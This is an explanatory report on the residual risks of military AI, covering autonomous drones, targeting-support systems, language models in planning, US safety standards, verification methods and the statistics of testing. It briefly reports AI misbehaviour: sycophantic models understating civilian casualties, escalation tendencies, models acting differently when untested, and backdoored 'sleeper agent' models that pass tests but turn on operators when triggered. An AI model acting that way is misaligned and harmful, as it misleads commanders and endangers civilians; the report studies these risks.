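# Residual risks of military AI: what technical testing can remove, and what is left to policy

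## What is residual risk, and which military AI systems does it concern?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use in weapons, targeting, intelligence, planning or command. Armed forces normally test these systems before relying on them, and the tests expose many faults that engineers can repair, but some danger always remains. Residual risk is the risk left after an armed force has applied all the safeguards it chose, such as better sensors, longer trials, rules for operators or limits on where a system may go.

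Many of these systems are already in service. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 examples from nine countries, using public data from 2019 to 2024, and marks 14 of them as deployed. The examples range from disposable drones to patrol ships and command software. Three kinds of system raise different problems for testers: weapons that select their own targets, software that recommends targets or actions to a person, and general-purpose language models used in planning and command.

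### Weapons, advisers and language models

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones struck a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. *NYT* (2026), a summary by the news site Meduza of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian officials and forensic experts concluded that the drones, of a type named Molniya, had no human pilot. The drones carried cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six that included the fatal one sent out no radio signals. They contained small Nvidia computers costing a few hundred dollars. One computer held terrain images for navigation and code that, according to the experts, showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to attack. According to this reconstruction, an operator programs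 the drone to fly to a place such as a gas station, and on arrival the drone picks the exact target itself, such as a propane tank.

The evidence comes from one side in the war, and the New York Times article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three, but the evidence fits earlier findings. Ukraine's defence intelligence agency had already said that another Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets autonomously (Hubina 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The Washington think tank CSIS judged in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia had likely fielded a fully autonomous system in combat. Ukraine is running its own trials of target-selecting AI in Crimea, according to a former defence minister cited by Meduza.

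Such a weapon would fail by attacking the wrong target. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that software can quite easily recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, because they look like nothing else on the battlefield. But both armies rely on civilian vehicles for much of their transport. A drone trained to attack vans near the front may therefore attack a family's van, and without a radio link nobody can call it back.

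Weapons that act on their own are older than modern AI. The Israeli Harpy, a munition that seeks out radars, entered service in the late 1980s. Some critics complain that the American definition of an autonomous weapon is broad enough to include naval mines. Simmons-Edler and colleagues distinguish older autonomous weapons from those built on machine learning by their behaviour. The Harpy is predictable because it follows a simple tracking function, whereas a machine learning system gets its behaviour from training data, and its makers can only partly explain why it reacts as it does.

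A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. Project Maven in the United States and Lavender in Israel are deployed examples. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes how an advanced version might work. It would combine intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to nearby civilians. An analyst selects a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target is about to move, the analyst limits the request to aircraft already in position. The system offers an option with a larger blast radius and revises its estimate of civilian harm. A commander and a military lawyer then weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes.

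When a system recommends targets, a failure would look like an ordinary recommendation. If the system has mistaken a civilian building for a military one, or used an outdated map, the entry on its target list still has a rank and a confidence level. If the commander approves it, the result is a mistaken strike that a human formally authorised.

General-purpose language models are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and can summarise, answer questions and draft plans on almost any subject. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, Anthropic's model Claude is reportedly part of the Maven Smart System, a product of the software company Palantir. The kinds of system therefore overlap, since a language model can be one component of a decision-support system. Language models still need separate treatment because their developers did not build them for a single military task, and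 nobody can list in advance everything a staff officer might ask. One failure that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give users the answer they seem to want. A model might give a planner a low estimate of civilian casualties only because the planner seems keen on a strike. Another failure is a tendency to recommend escalation, which researchers have observed in simulated nuclear crises.

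### What testers check, and how engineers measure risk

Two words that sound alike describe much of what testers do. Verification checks that a system meets its written specification. Validation checks that the system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. The distinction comes from systems engineering, and *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, an essay from Georgetown University and the University of Iowa, applies it to AI weapons. Suppose a specification demands that a drone recognise 95 per cent of armoured vehicles in daylight. A drone that does so passes verification. If the enemy travels mostly in civilian cars, it fails validation, since the specification asked for the wrong thing. (Arms-control specialists also use "verification" for checking that a state keeps an agreement. "Checking compliance" is a clearer name for that.)

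Technical assurance, the wider term, covers all the design, analysis, testing and monitoring that give grounds for confidence in a system, including work that continues after the system enters service.

The US armed forces use a system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, to measure how much risk is left. The current edition is 882E with Change 1, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). Its basic definitions date from *MIL-STD-882E* (Rodriguez, 2012). A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, and a mishap is an event that causes unintentional death, injury, damage or loss. Risk combines the severity of the mishap with the probability that it will occur.

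The standard sorts severity into four categories and probability into six levels, and a matrix assigns a risk level to each pair. The table also shows where a hypothetical hazard would fall, in which a reusable armed drone mistakes a civilian van for a military truck and attacks it.

| Severity | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable | F: eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
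| 1: catastrophic | High | High (the hazard before safeguards) | High | Serious (the hazard after safeguards) | Medium | No risk left |
| 2: critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium | No risk left |
| 3: marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium | No risk left |
| 4: negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | No risk left |

The mistake could kill someone, which puts it in category 1, catastrophic. Suppose early trials suggest that it will happen several times in the life of one drone. That is probability level B, so the hazard is coded 1B, which means high risk. The engineers make the drone wait until two different sensors agree, and they add an abort command that works after launch. The commander restricts it to an area with little civilian traffic. If new trials and analysis support the judgement that the mistake is unlikely but possible, the hazard moves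 to 1D, which means serious risk. This is the residual risk, and an official of suitable rank has to accept it before anyone uses the drone.

The safeguards made a death less likely but no less severe, so only the hazard's probability rating in the table changed. Under the standard, "remote" means that an event is unlikely but possible for a single drone, but that it "can reasonably be expected to occur" across a whole fleet. An air force that buys several hundred of these drones should therefore plan on such an attack happening at some point.

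Two features of the matrix matter more for AI than for brakes or fuses. First, the main text of the standard describes the probability levels only in words, so someone has to judge which level fits, and that judgement can be no more reliable than the trials it is based on. Second, the top severity category starts at one death or a loss of more than $10 million, so it would include both a strike on one van and an exchange of fire that starts a war.

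The standard no longer uses the term residual risk. The 2000 edition, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety*, used "residual mishap risk" to mean the risk remaining once engineers had used or exhausted every means of reducing it. Rodriguez gives two reasons for the change. Since March 2007 the Pentagon had required officials to accept a known risk each time people were to be exposed to it, while the old concept called for acceptance only once. The old concept also encouraged programmes to "close" a hazard and stop looking for improvements. The 2012 edition therefore uses the terms initial risk, target risk, which is the level a programme plans to reach, and event risk, which applies to a particular configuration during a particular test or fielding. The broader term is still useful for comparing the risk that engineering removes with the risk it leaves, provided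 that nobody treats residual risk as fixed once testing ends. It can change within weeks when software is updated or moved to a new theatre of war.

None of this was written with machine learning in mind. According to slides from a conference of the NDIA, an American defence industry association, 882E contained no guidance on AI. The September 2023 changes, listed in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), concern civilian harm and points of wording.

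### Why risk remains after testing

Risk can remain after testing for four reasons: the tests missed a fault, nobody could test the conditions that later arose, the danger comes from outside the single system, or the system works as intended and someone misuses it.

The most familiar kind of residual risk comes from missed faults, which the right test would have exposed if anyone had run it. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* calls the range of scenarios to test "immense, if not infinite", because AI weapons perform complex tasks in unpredictable surroundings and do not always respond in the same way. An enemy can also hide a fault in a system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models that someone has tampered with so that they behave normally in tests but turn against their operators when a particular trigger appears. Experiments suggest that such behaviour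 can survive safety measures, including tests in which specialists play the attacker. More and better testing reduces this part of the risk, though each further fault tends to take more work to find.

Other conditions cannot be tested before a war begins, because no test range can reproduce an opponent's next tactic or a city after a month of shelling. Every weapon has this problem to some degree, but it is worse for AI because of brittleness, a sharp drop in performance when conditions differ from the training data, sometimes in ways that a person would think irrelevant. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a system trained on many landscapes but field-tested only in temperate Europe. It may do badly in the tropics, partly because the engineers kept adjusting it to suit the European trials. One answer is to approve a system only for a stated operating envelope, meaning the places,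 weather, targets, time and opponents that its tests covered, but this works only as long as the war stays within those conditions.

Some dangers come from outside the system, so even a perfect test of it would not find them. Operators tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is called automation bias, and haste makes this worse. Danger can also come from encounters between rival states. An armed patrol robot on a tense border might mistake warning shots for an attack and fire back. If the other side's systems respond just as quickly, the exchange could escalate too fast for the people in charge on both sides to control, even though each machine had passed its own tests. Even before any system is deployed, states can enter a security dilemma, in which one state arms for its own protection and its rivals feel less safe and arm in turn. AI makes this worse, as *Just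 preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues, because a weapon's AI is in its software, where a rival cannot see it. A government that fears falling behind then has a reason to cut its own testing short.

The remaining case is a system that does exactly what its makers intended. If the Ukrainian reconstruction of the Zaporizhzhia attack is right, an operator sent a drone to a gas station, it attacked, and nothing malfunctioned. Whether the attack was lawful depends on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. Reliability tests don't measure whether an attack meets those requirements, and more accurate recognition software would only have made the drone better at finding propane tanks.

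The US standard mostly leaves this case aside because a mishap is by definition unintentional. Change 1 partly extends the standard beyond mishaps. It defines civilian harm as death, injury or damage to civilian objects resulting from military operations, and directs engineers to include requirements for reducing such harm in a system's specification. The Pentagon's plan behind the change, which Hales quotes, names features such as an abort after launch and an adjustable explosive yield. These features help spare civilians only if the commander wants to spare them.

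### Two views of what to do about it

One view is that sound engineering under existing law is enough. American policy already calls for rigorous verification, validation and realistic testing of autonomous weapons, according to *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024). *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), in the Uruguayan newspaper El País, reports that some experts maintain AI weapons are safer.

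The other view is that some of the risks need new rules or agreements between states. El País reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes the use of AI weapons with no human involved. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want regulation specifically for weapons that depend on machine learning. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend its directive on autonomous weapons to decision-support systems, which the directive does not now cover.

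## What do the methods of technical assurance establish?

The view that sound engineering is enough depends on how much engineers can show about a system. They gather their evidence in stages, from the first written requirement to the last update in service, and at every stage they rely on assumptions that the results cannot confirm. Two Department of Defense guidebooks describe this work. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) begins by acknowledging that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers machines that act physically on their own, but not software that only advises a person.

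### Requirements and data

Technical assurance begins with a written statement of what the system should do and where. The Department of Defense tells programmes to state what a system must achieve rather than how, to set measurable goals, and to record the operating constraints they have assumed. For the hypothetical drone that must tell military trucks from civilian vans, that might mean recognising trucks at 800 metres, in daylight, in open country, against an enemy that does not disguise its vehicles. The condition about disguise is easy to forget, because a team that has only photographed undisguised trucks may not notice that it is assuming it.

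In ordinary software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and back. Machine learning often breaks this trace because nobody wrote the system's behaviour line by line. Where the trace fails, the British Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires teams to show that the learning algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement. Teams must also analyse the hazards that AI introduces and describe the operating context, including the statistical make-up of the training and test data. These steps give testers a standard to test against, provided the teams foresaw the conditions that matter.

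The next checks are on the data, which the Ministry of Defence requires in three separate sets. Developers train the model on one set and use another to judge when it has learned enough. An independent team keeps the third, the verification set, for its own check. The data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For the drone, completeness means pictures from across the whole operating envelope, and accuracy includes pictures from the same type of camera that the drone will carry. Balance may mean showing the model more ambulances than it would meet on a real road, so that it learns to recognise them. Artificial images need special care, because a network may react to features in them that a person would never notice. These checks can establish that the examples match the stated envelope, but not that the envelope matches the conditions the drone will meet in war.

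The British directive's cover note describes it as an "aiming point", since many of the supporting tools were still in development when it appeared. Part 2, the guidance on how to apply the directive, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a Ministry-backed ethics tool. The Defence AI Centre has also published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as following the life cycle of a system.

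### Laboratory tests and simulation

In the laboratory, testers run the trained model on examples that were not used in training and count each kind of error, such as vans labelled as trucks and trucks labelled as vans. They also change the inputs slightly to see how much the outputs change. When nobody knows the right answer for an input, testers may still know how changing the input should affect the output, and they can check for that instead, a method called metamorphic testing. For example, rotating a photograph by two degrees should not change the label, whatever the vehicle is.

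Laboratory tests are easy to repeat, but they give limited information about the inputs that lie between the tested ones. Aircraft engineers know that problems cluster around the speed of sound, so they test at closely spaced points there. The Department of Defense observes in its AI guidebook that, for most machine learning models, no theory predicts where such problems will occur. They can occur anywhere in the range of inputs, including the middle. Deciding how far to generalise from a limited number of trials is therefore a separate statistical problem.

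Simulation lets testers try many more situations. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended exploring thousands of cases in simulation and then running real trials to check that simulated and real behaviour match at the extremes. The most faithful simulations run the system's actual software in real time on artificial sensor data. To use them, the government needs to have bought the rights to the software, and it needs people who can update the simulation for each new version.

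A simulation may also leave out something that the network reacts to, such as dust on a lens or a slight delay in a sensor signal. The simulation's builder might think such a detail irrelevant, but omitting it could change the result. Engineers check simulations against live trials, but the most valuable simulated cases are too dangerous or complex to stage, so there are few live results to compare. Statistical methods cannot make up for missing live data where the system's behaviour may change abruptly.

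Testers can reduce the gap by making tests more realistic in steps. The Department of Defense suggests trying autonomy software first in a physics model, then on a small uncrewed aircraft, then on a specially equipped fighter, and finally on the intended platform. Each step is cheaper and safer than the next, but its results carry over only as far as the stand-in resembles the final aircraft.

### What can a proof about a neural network cover?

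Every method described so far samples a system's behaviour. Formal verification uses mathematics to cover all behaviour within stated bounds. The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its developers trained 45 small neural networks to replace a lookup table that was too large for the aircraft's computers. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a program that could prove statements about these networks.

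Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It then scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict", which means no turn is necessary, to a strong turn left or right. Verification proceeds in three steps:

1. The engineers state a property. One of them was that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.
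2. They mark out the region of inputs to which the property applies. Here the distance lay between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the other aircraft's bearing was within about three and a half degrees of straight ahead, and the angles and speeds had limits of their own.
3. The program looks for an input in that region that breaks the property. If it can show that none exists, the property holds for every point in the region, including all the points no tester would ever have tried. If one exists, the program returns it as a counterexample, which engineers can feed to the network to see the failure for themselves.

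Katz and colleagues proved this property for the 42 networks they tested. They found a counterexample to another property, and the program ran out of time on a third.

The difficulty is the number of cases. Each neuron in these networks outputs zero when its input is negative and passes a positive input through unchanged. If every neuron is fixed as "on" or "off", the network is a set of linear equations, which a computer can solve easily. But a network with 300 such neurons has 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex was practical because it left most neurons undecided and split a case in two only when it had to.

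A toy network shows how a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Let the output be y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), and suppose the property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5 for any x between 0 and 2. A crude estimate subtracts the smallest possible value of the second term, 0, from the largest possible value of the first, 2. This gives an upper bound of 2, which is too high to prove the property. The verification program therefore splits the region at x = 1. When x is at most 1, the second term is zero, so y equals x and is at most 1. When x is greater than 1, both terms are active, and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The property therefore holds for every x between 0 and 2. If the property were instead that y never exceeds 0.8, the program could return x = 0.9 as a counterexample.

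The strongest modern tools use a refined version of this approach. They compute upper and lower bounds for each layer of the network in turn, and split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest contest between such tools. The contest still includes the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 parameters each. Its largest network is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, more than ten thousand times as many. The tools may be unable to answer some questions about the networks in the contest. A tool that runs out of time scores nothing, and the question stays open.

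The properties checked for the larger networks are also narrower. The region for ACAS Xu covers a whole class of encounters in the air, while the region for VGG-16 covers only small changes to particular photographs, from a single pixel up to all 150,528 pixel values. Some modern designs are hard to verify even at a small scale. The team that proposed vision transformers (a newer type of image network) for the contest cut them down to two or three layers to make verification manageable. The resulting models label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, so a proof that their labels are stable does not show that the labels are correct.

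For the drone, a proof of this kind could establish that tiny changes of brightness in one photograph of a van will not change the label to "truck", but it would not cover the same van under a tarpaulin. Nobody can mathematically define the set of all images that show a civilian van, so no proof can cover them all.

Rounding adds a smaller gap, because many verification programs assume exact arithmetic, while the computer running the network rounds its numbers. Under earlier contest rules, a proof of a property and a counterexample to it could in principle both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues describe stricter checks that remove most such conflicts, but a counterexample very close to the boundary can still appear or vanish depending on how the computation is done. A weapon's maker should therefore leave a margin between the proved limit and the dangerous one, and verify the version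 of the network installed in the weapon.

### Trials with people and friendly attackers

Field trials test a system with real sensors and crews in real weather. They measure how the machine and its users perform together, which no proof or simulation can do. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

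Few such measurements exist. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, point out that AI usually needs very many test runs, while a programme might get a few tens of human participants at best. They also explain that testing the software alone can mislead, because software that is right 95 per cent of the time, but whose errors its operators struggle to correct, may do worse in use than software that is right 90 per cent of the time and works well with its crew. Many designs rely on a person to correct the machine's errors, but Helmer and colleagues found that testers generally do not check whether people do so. Testers also often overlook cases in which a person overrides a machine that was right.

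When evidence about a system is limited, a military can field it gradually. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* recommends approving a few functions first, while trials continue on those that need stronger evidence. An army might let a drone navigate by itself for a year before letting it choose a target.

Before a system is fielded, a friendly test team, called a red team, also plays the enemy. It may feed the system false signals, attack its software or disguise the targets. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* recommends that governments have red teams attack the reasoning behind a design as well as the finished product. A successful attack shows that a weakness exists and how to exploit it, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the system is secure, because the red team may not think like the enemy. The Department of Defense lists the red team's ability to do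 so as the method's main assumption.

### Runtime monitors and the X-62A

Another approach is to limit the consequences if the AI fails. A runtime monitor is a simpler component that tracks the AI during use and overrides it when it leaves safe limits. The Department of Defense describes an arrangement in which a learned model runs alongside a less capable but more dependable alternative, and a decision module continually chooses between their outputs. The module may check whether the current situation was rare in training, whether the input or output lies outside the range seen in training, or whether a tiny change in the input would alter the output. If any of these is true, it switches to the alternative.

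The best-known military demonstration used the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies in California. AI agents flew it as part of the Air Combat Evolution programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA and the Air Force announced in April 2024 that the agents had flown 21 test flights since December 2022. The flights included mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour, with the aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other.

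The dangers were overstressing the aircraft, hitting the ground and colliding with the other jet. Automatic cut-outs could take the AI off the controls when the aircraft reached preset limits, and the safety pilots on board could also switch it off. According to DARPA, the pilots did not need to do so during the dogfights. Over the 21 flights, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code, an unusually fast pace for aviation. The automatic cut-outs help to explain why this pace was tolerable. The Department of Defense notes that runtime protection of this kind lets testers explore riskier behaviour, because a fault in the AI is less likely to destroy the aircraft.

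The flights showed that learned software could fly a fighter at close quarters and follow the safety rules of air combat training. Officials did not disclose who won the dogfights, and the agents fired no weapons. The result depended on heavy instrumentation and expert pilots ready to take over, neither of which a cheap drone without a radio link has.

Monitors also need testing. Testers have to show that the monitor detects in time when the model has become unreliable, that control transfers smoothly, and that the alternative can handle the situation in which it takes over, which may be the middle of a steep turn. Defining the limits is hard too, because they may depend on speed, height, distance and many other quantities at once.

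Above all, a monitor can enforce only what it can measure. It can keep the drone inside a rectangle on the map, because a position is a few numbers. To stop the drone from attacking a civilian van, the monitor would have to recognise civilian vans, and the drone's ability to do that is already in doubt. A second recogniser might help if it made different mistakes from the first, but testers would have to show that it did.

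### The safety case and the years in service

By this time a programme has thousands of results of different kinds. A safety case, or assurance case, arranges them into a written argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. It should also list and answer "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false.

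The main claim about the drone might be that it is acceptably unlikely to attack a civilian van within its operating envelope. One supporting claim would be that the drone attacks only when two different sensors agree. A critic could reply that mud from the road may blind both sensors at once. That objection might never have come up in separate reports on each sensor, and it can be tested in a trial. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a framework built on such claims, intended to let the Pentagon field AI quickly without overlooking critical risks.

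A safety case is only as strong as the evidence and the standard behind it. The Department of Defense concedes that it is hard to determine how much confidence a whole case deserves when parts of it rest on judgement. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering without keeping their meaning. Traditional safety cases measure a system against a risk threshold that society has accepted. Khlaaf and Myers West write that no such threshold exists for AI, so developers set their own. The same objection applies to the drone, because the main claim of its safety case has no fixed meaning until someone with authority decides what "acceptably unlikely" means.

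Testing continues after the system enters service. The Department of Defense expects this to be necessary for future autonomous systems, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the worst failures are very rare. Engineers compare the data the system receives in the field with the data used in training and testing. A growing difference, called drift, means that the old results may no longer apply. If they retrain the model, its performance will change again, by an amount nobody can generally predict. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* therefore calls for new tests before every redeployment to a different environment.

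All of this requires data from fielded systems. The Department of Defense recommends keeping diagnostic instruments on these systems even though the instruments add weight and use power. An attack drone that flies without a radio link and destroys itself on impact returns no data. Its makers may learn from a reconnaissance photograph or the enemy's news reports that it hit something, but not why it selected that target.

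The table compares the methods. Formal verification is the only one that gives a guarantee in the strict sense, and the guarantee is conditional.

| Method | What it guarantees or shows | Assumptions | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and operating envelope | Guarantees nothing; fixes what counts as success, and where | The authors foresaw the conditions that matter | Experts' time at the start |
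| Data checks | Shows that the examples match the envelope | The labels are right and the envelope matches the war | Collecting and labelling separate sets |
| Laboratory tests | Show error rates on known examples | New inputs resemble the examples | Low for each test |
| Simulation | Shows behaviour in thousands of scenarios | The simulated sensors, timing and surroundings are realistic | High initial cost; rights to the software |
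| Formal verification | Guarantees that a property holds for every input in a region | The property and region are the right ones; the fielded network matches the one analysed | Specialists; computing time that can grow steeply with size |
| Field trials | Show the performance of real crews and equipment | Crews and conditions resemble those of combat | Ranges, equipment and people; few runs |
| Friendly attack | Shows that particular weaknesses exist | The red team thinks like the enemy | A skilled team, with repeats after updates |
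| Runtime monitor | Keeps the system within limits, if the monitor itself works | The limits are measurable and the alternative is safe | Extra equipment, computing and tests |
| Safety case | Shows why the evidence supports a decision | The evidence is sound and the standard agreed | Long preparation and constant upkeep |
| Monitoring after fielding | Shows drift and faults that appear in use | Data come back and someone acts on them | Instruments, data links and analysts for years |

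### Could proofs cover the whole system?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes making proof central to AI safety. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

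The case for formal proof is strongest where a single failure would be catastrophic. Tests cannot rule out a rare disaster, and an AI system might behave differently when it is not being tested. A proof does not depend on observing a failure. Writing one also requires stating assumptions that would otherwise stay implicit, so sceptics can challenge them one at a time. The world model used in the proof need not be perfectly detailed, since it can include uncertainty and err on the side of caution.

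Critics reply that a proof is only as good as its specification and its model of the world. In the verification contest, for example, one network steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. The earlier paper that introduced this network made verification manageable by adding a second network, which generates the images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. A verifier can then reason about four numbers instead of thousands of pixels. But the proof covers only images the generator can produce, so it does not apply to a snow-covered taxiway if the generator cannot produce one.

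The labor needed to write proofs has fallen fast. In 2026, AI agents wrote very large computer-checked proofs of mathematical theorems. Proofs about military software that were once too laborious to attempt may therefore become practical.

However, mathematicians had agreed on exactly what each theorem said before the agents began. Some military requirements are nearly as clear. Engineers can state precisely that an abort command must take effect within two seconds, or that two parts of a program must never block each other, and they can prove such properties for much of the conventional software around a neural network. The rule "attack only military trucks" is harder to specify, because it needs a definition of a military truck that still works when soldiers drive civilian vans and families drive old army lorries. The legal duty to avoid disproportionate harm is harder still, because a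 commander has to weigh the expected civilian losses against the military value of a particular attack, and that value can change while the drone is in the air.

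## How much can a limited number of tests show?

Nobody can yet prove that a drone will attack only military trucks, so an air force has to estimate from trials how often it will attack something else. Suppose testers present the drone with a civilian van 300 times and it never attacks. The drone may be very reliable, but one that attacks one van in every 200 would also pass this test about 22 per cent of the time.

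### What a run of clean trials proves

Let p be the probability that the drone fails in any one trial. Its chance of passing that trial is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers then ask which failure rate would give a clean run only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n.

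The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this value of p the 95 per cent upper limit, and for 300 trials without an error it is 0.99 per cent. If drones of this type meet 1,000 vans a day, a flawless test result is still compatible with about ten wrongful attacks a day.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures at that limit, with 1,000 engagements a day |
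|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 trials without a failure, and each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many. A single failure raises the number of trials needed, from 299 to 473 for a rate below 1 per cent.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95 per cent means only that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. The figure is easily misread as the probability that the drone is good enough.

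Trials with crews are rarely large enough to reach the lower rows of the table. If a programme tests a system with 30 operators and no failures occur, it still cannot rule out a failure rate of 9 per cent. Equipment is also scarce. The Pentagon has traditionally run its initial operational tests on the small first batch from the production line, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

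### Rare targets and false alarms

Even with an accurately measured error rate, a commander cannot work out how often the system's alarms are right. That also depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the system scans.

If 100 of 10,000 vehicles are military trucks, a detector that finds 95 per cent of the trucks will flag 95 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 9,900 vehicles, it will raise 99 false alarms, and only 95 of its 194 alarms, or 49 per cent, will be right. On a test set with equal numbers of trucks and civilian vehicles, 99 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be right. Balanced data help a model learn to recognise rare objects, but testing on such data can overstate how often its alarms will be right in use.

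For 90 per cent of the alarms on that road to be correct, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. To show that they had, they would need about 3,000 trials on civilian vehicles alone, with no false alarms.

A single accuracy figure shows none of this. The detector makes 104 errors on the 10,000 vehicles, while a useless one that never raised an alarm would make only 100, so testers need to record false alarms and misses separately. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that logs that only count failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to interpret them cautiously.

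### Why the real uncertainty is larger

The 3/n rule requires independent trials, but real trials come in batches that share a range, a crew and the weather. Suppose the testers make the 300 flights over 30 days, ten a day, and each day's flights all succeed or fail together. The testers then have only 30 independent results, and the upper limit rises from 1 per cent to 9.5 per cent.

Weaker links between trials matter as well. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with one extra number, λ, the probability that another failure follows a failure. The chance of n clean trials becomes

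(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹.

A drone that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 independent trials. If its failures come in runs averaging ten, so that λ is 0.9, the chance is 73 per cent. When λ is 1, every trial repeats the result of the first, so more trials add no information.

Salako and Zhao also show that a cautious assessor's confidence can rise and then fall during a run of tests with no recorded failures. After enough successes, the assessor has to take seriously the possibility that the tests were too easy or that the scoring missed failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes some assessments in which assuming the tests were independent made almost no difference, and others in which the effect was too great to ignore.

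Test conditions are not a random sample of war either. Suppose the drone wrongly attacks 0.1 per cent of the vans it meets in open country and 5 per cent of those in towns. If 98 per cent of the trials take place in open country, the average failure rate is about 0.2 per cent. If half the encounters in the war are in towns, the same drone's failure rate rises to 2.6 per cent. The war may also bring conditions that no trial included, which is a form of distribution shift. Helmer and colleagues say that testers have no demonstrated way to gauge the unknown risk that biased samples leave.

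Drones in a fleet can also fail all at once, because hundreds of them may carry the same trained model. Suppose 1,000 drones each fly once a day, with a 0.1 per cent chance of a wrongful attack per flight. If they fail independently, the fleet makes about one wrongful attack a day, and almost never ten on the same day. But if every failure has the same cause, such as an unusual haze that appears on one day in 1,000 and makes every drone fail, the average is still one a day, but all 1,000 wrongful attacks happen on the day of the haze. A 300-day trial would have a 74 per cent chance of missing the haze, whether it used one drone or all 1,000.

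Updates also weaken the evidence, because the earlier trials tested a different program. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that there is no limit to how much worse this can make a system. They saw no way to regain confidence except another long run without failure. Because the X-62A teams kept changing the software, their 21 flights cannot count as 21 trials of the final version.

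### The problem of very high reliability

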